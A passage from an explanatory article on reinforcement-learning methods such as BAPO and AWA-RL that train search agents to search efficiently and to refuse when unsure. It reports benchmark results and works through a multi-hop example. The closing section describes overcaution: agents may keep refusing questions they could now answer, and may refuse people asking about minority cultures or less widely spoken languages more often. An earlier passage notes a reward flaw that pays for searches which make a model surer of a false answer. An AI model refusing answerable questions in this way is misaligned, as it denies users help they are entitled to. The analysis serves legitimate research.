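The reward for a right answer also includes the average of these scores. A 7B agent trained this way searched 20.9% less on single-hop questions and 6.6% more on multi-hop questions than one trained with the strongest rival method. Its average score was 69.3, compared with 67.2 for the other agent.

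One of the paper's examples, a question about the father of the performer of *Je dis aime*, shows why the extra searches help. The rival agent put both hops into one query. It got back passages on the right singer, Matthieu Chedid, and on another singer, Thomas Dutronc, and answered with Dutronc's father. The new agent identified Chedid first and then searched for his father, Louis Chedid.

The fourth step is the weak point, because a passage that makes the model surer of a false conclusion also raises the expected accuracy, and the search is rewarded. Ralph Pappier's page might have had this effect in the search for the director of *Winds of the Pampas*. The curve can't correct for this, because Sun and colleagues fitted it to conclusions that the model drew without the latest passages. However, when they checked 10,000 searches with a separate judge model, larger rises in expected accuracy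 went with larger rises in judged accuracy on average. Neither method rewards refusals, and neither paper reports whether the remaining failures were errors or refusals.

### Size, sources and questions

The largest model in any of these experiments has 14 billion parameters, and most have 3 to 8 billion. Within that range, the benefit does not appear to shrink as models get larger. Compared with ordinary training, BAPO raised average precision by 7.8 points at 3B, 6.1 at 7B and 9.1 at 14B, and lowered accuracy by 0.3, 1.1 and 2.6 points, respectively. The increase in accuracy loss with model size could be due to chance, given how much similar runs differ.

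Much larger models might behave better under a fixed refusal reward, because collapse starts from a shortage of right answers and larger models would answer more questions correctly. But they might also need harder training questions, which would bring the shortage back. Google's Gemini 4 models had hallucination rates of 4% on AA-Omniscience, which shows that leading models can be made to guess rarely. However, those models answered from memory, and it isn't possible to tell from a score which kind of training produced it.

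Nearly all the search training used a fixed copy of Wikipedia. A search that fails there usually fails the same way again, so an agent can learn fairly well what it can't find. The live web has more pages that nearly fit. Xuan and colleagues tested their agents on the live web, but those agents state a confidence and don't refuse. Liu and colleagues say they stayed with Wikipedia because of the cost of commercial search.

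BAPO and AWA-RL both treat a question as worth refusing if the agent fails to answer it within its training search budget, which was three searches for BAPO and up to 20 rounds for AWA-RL. An agent later given a larger budget or a better search engine could keep refusing questions it can now answer. Zhang and colleagues also raise the concern that models tend to know less about minority cultures and less widely spoken languages. An agent trained to refuse where it usually fails would more often refuse people who ask about those subjects.
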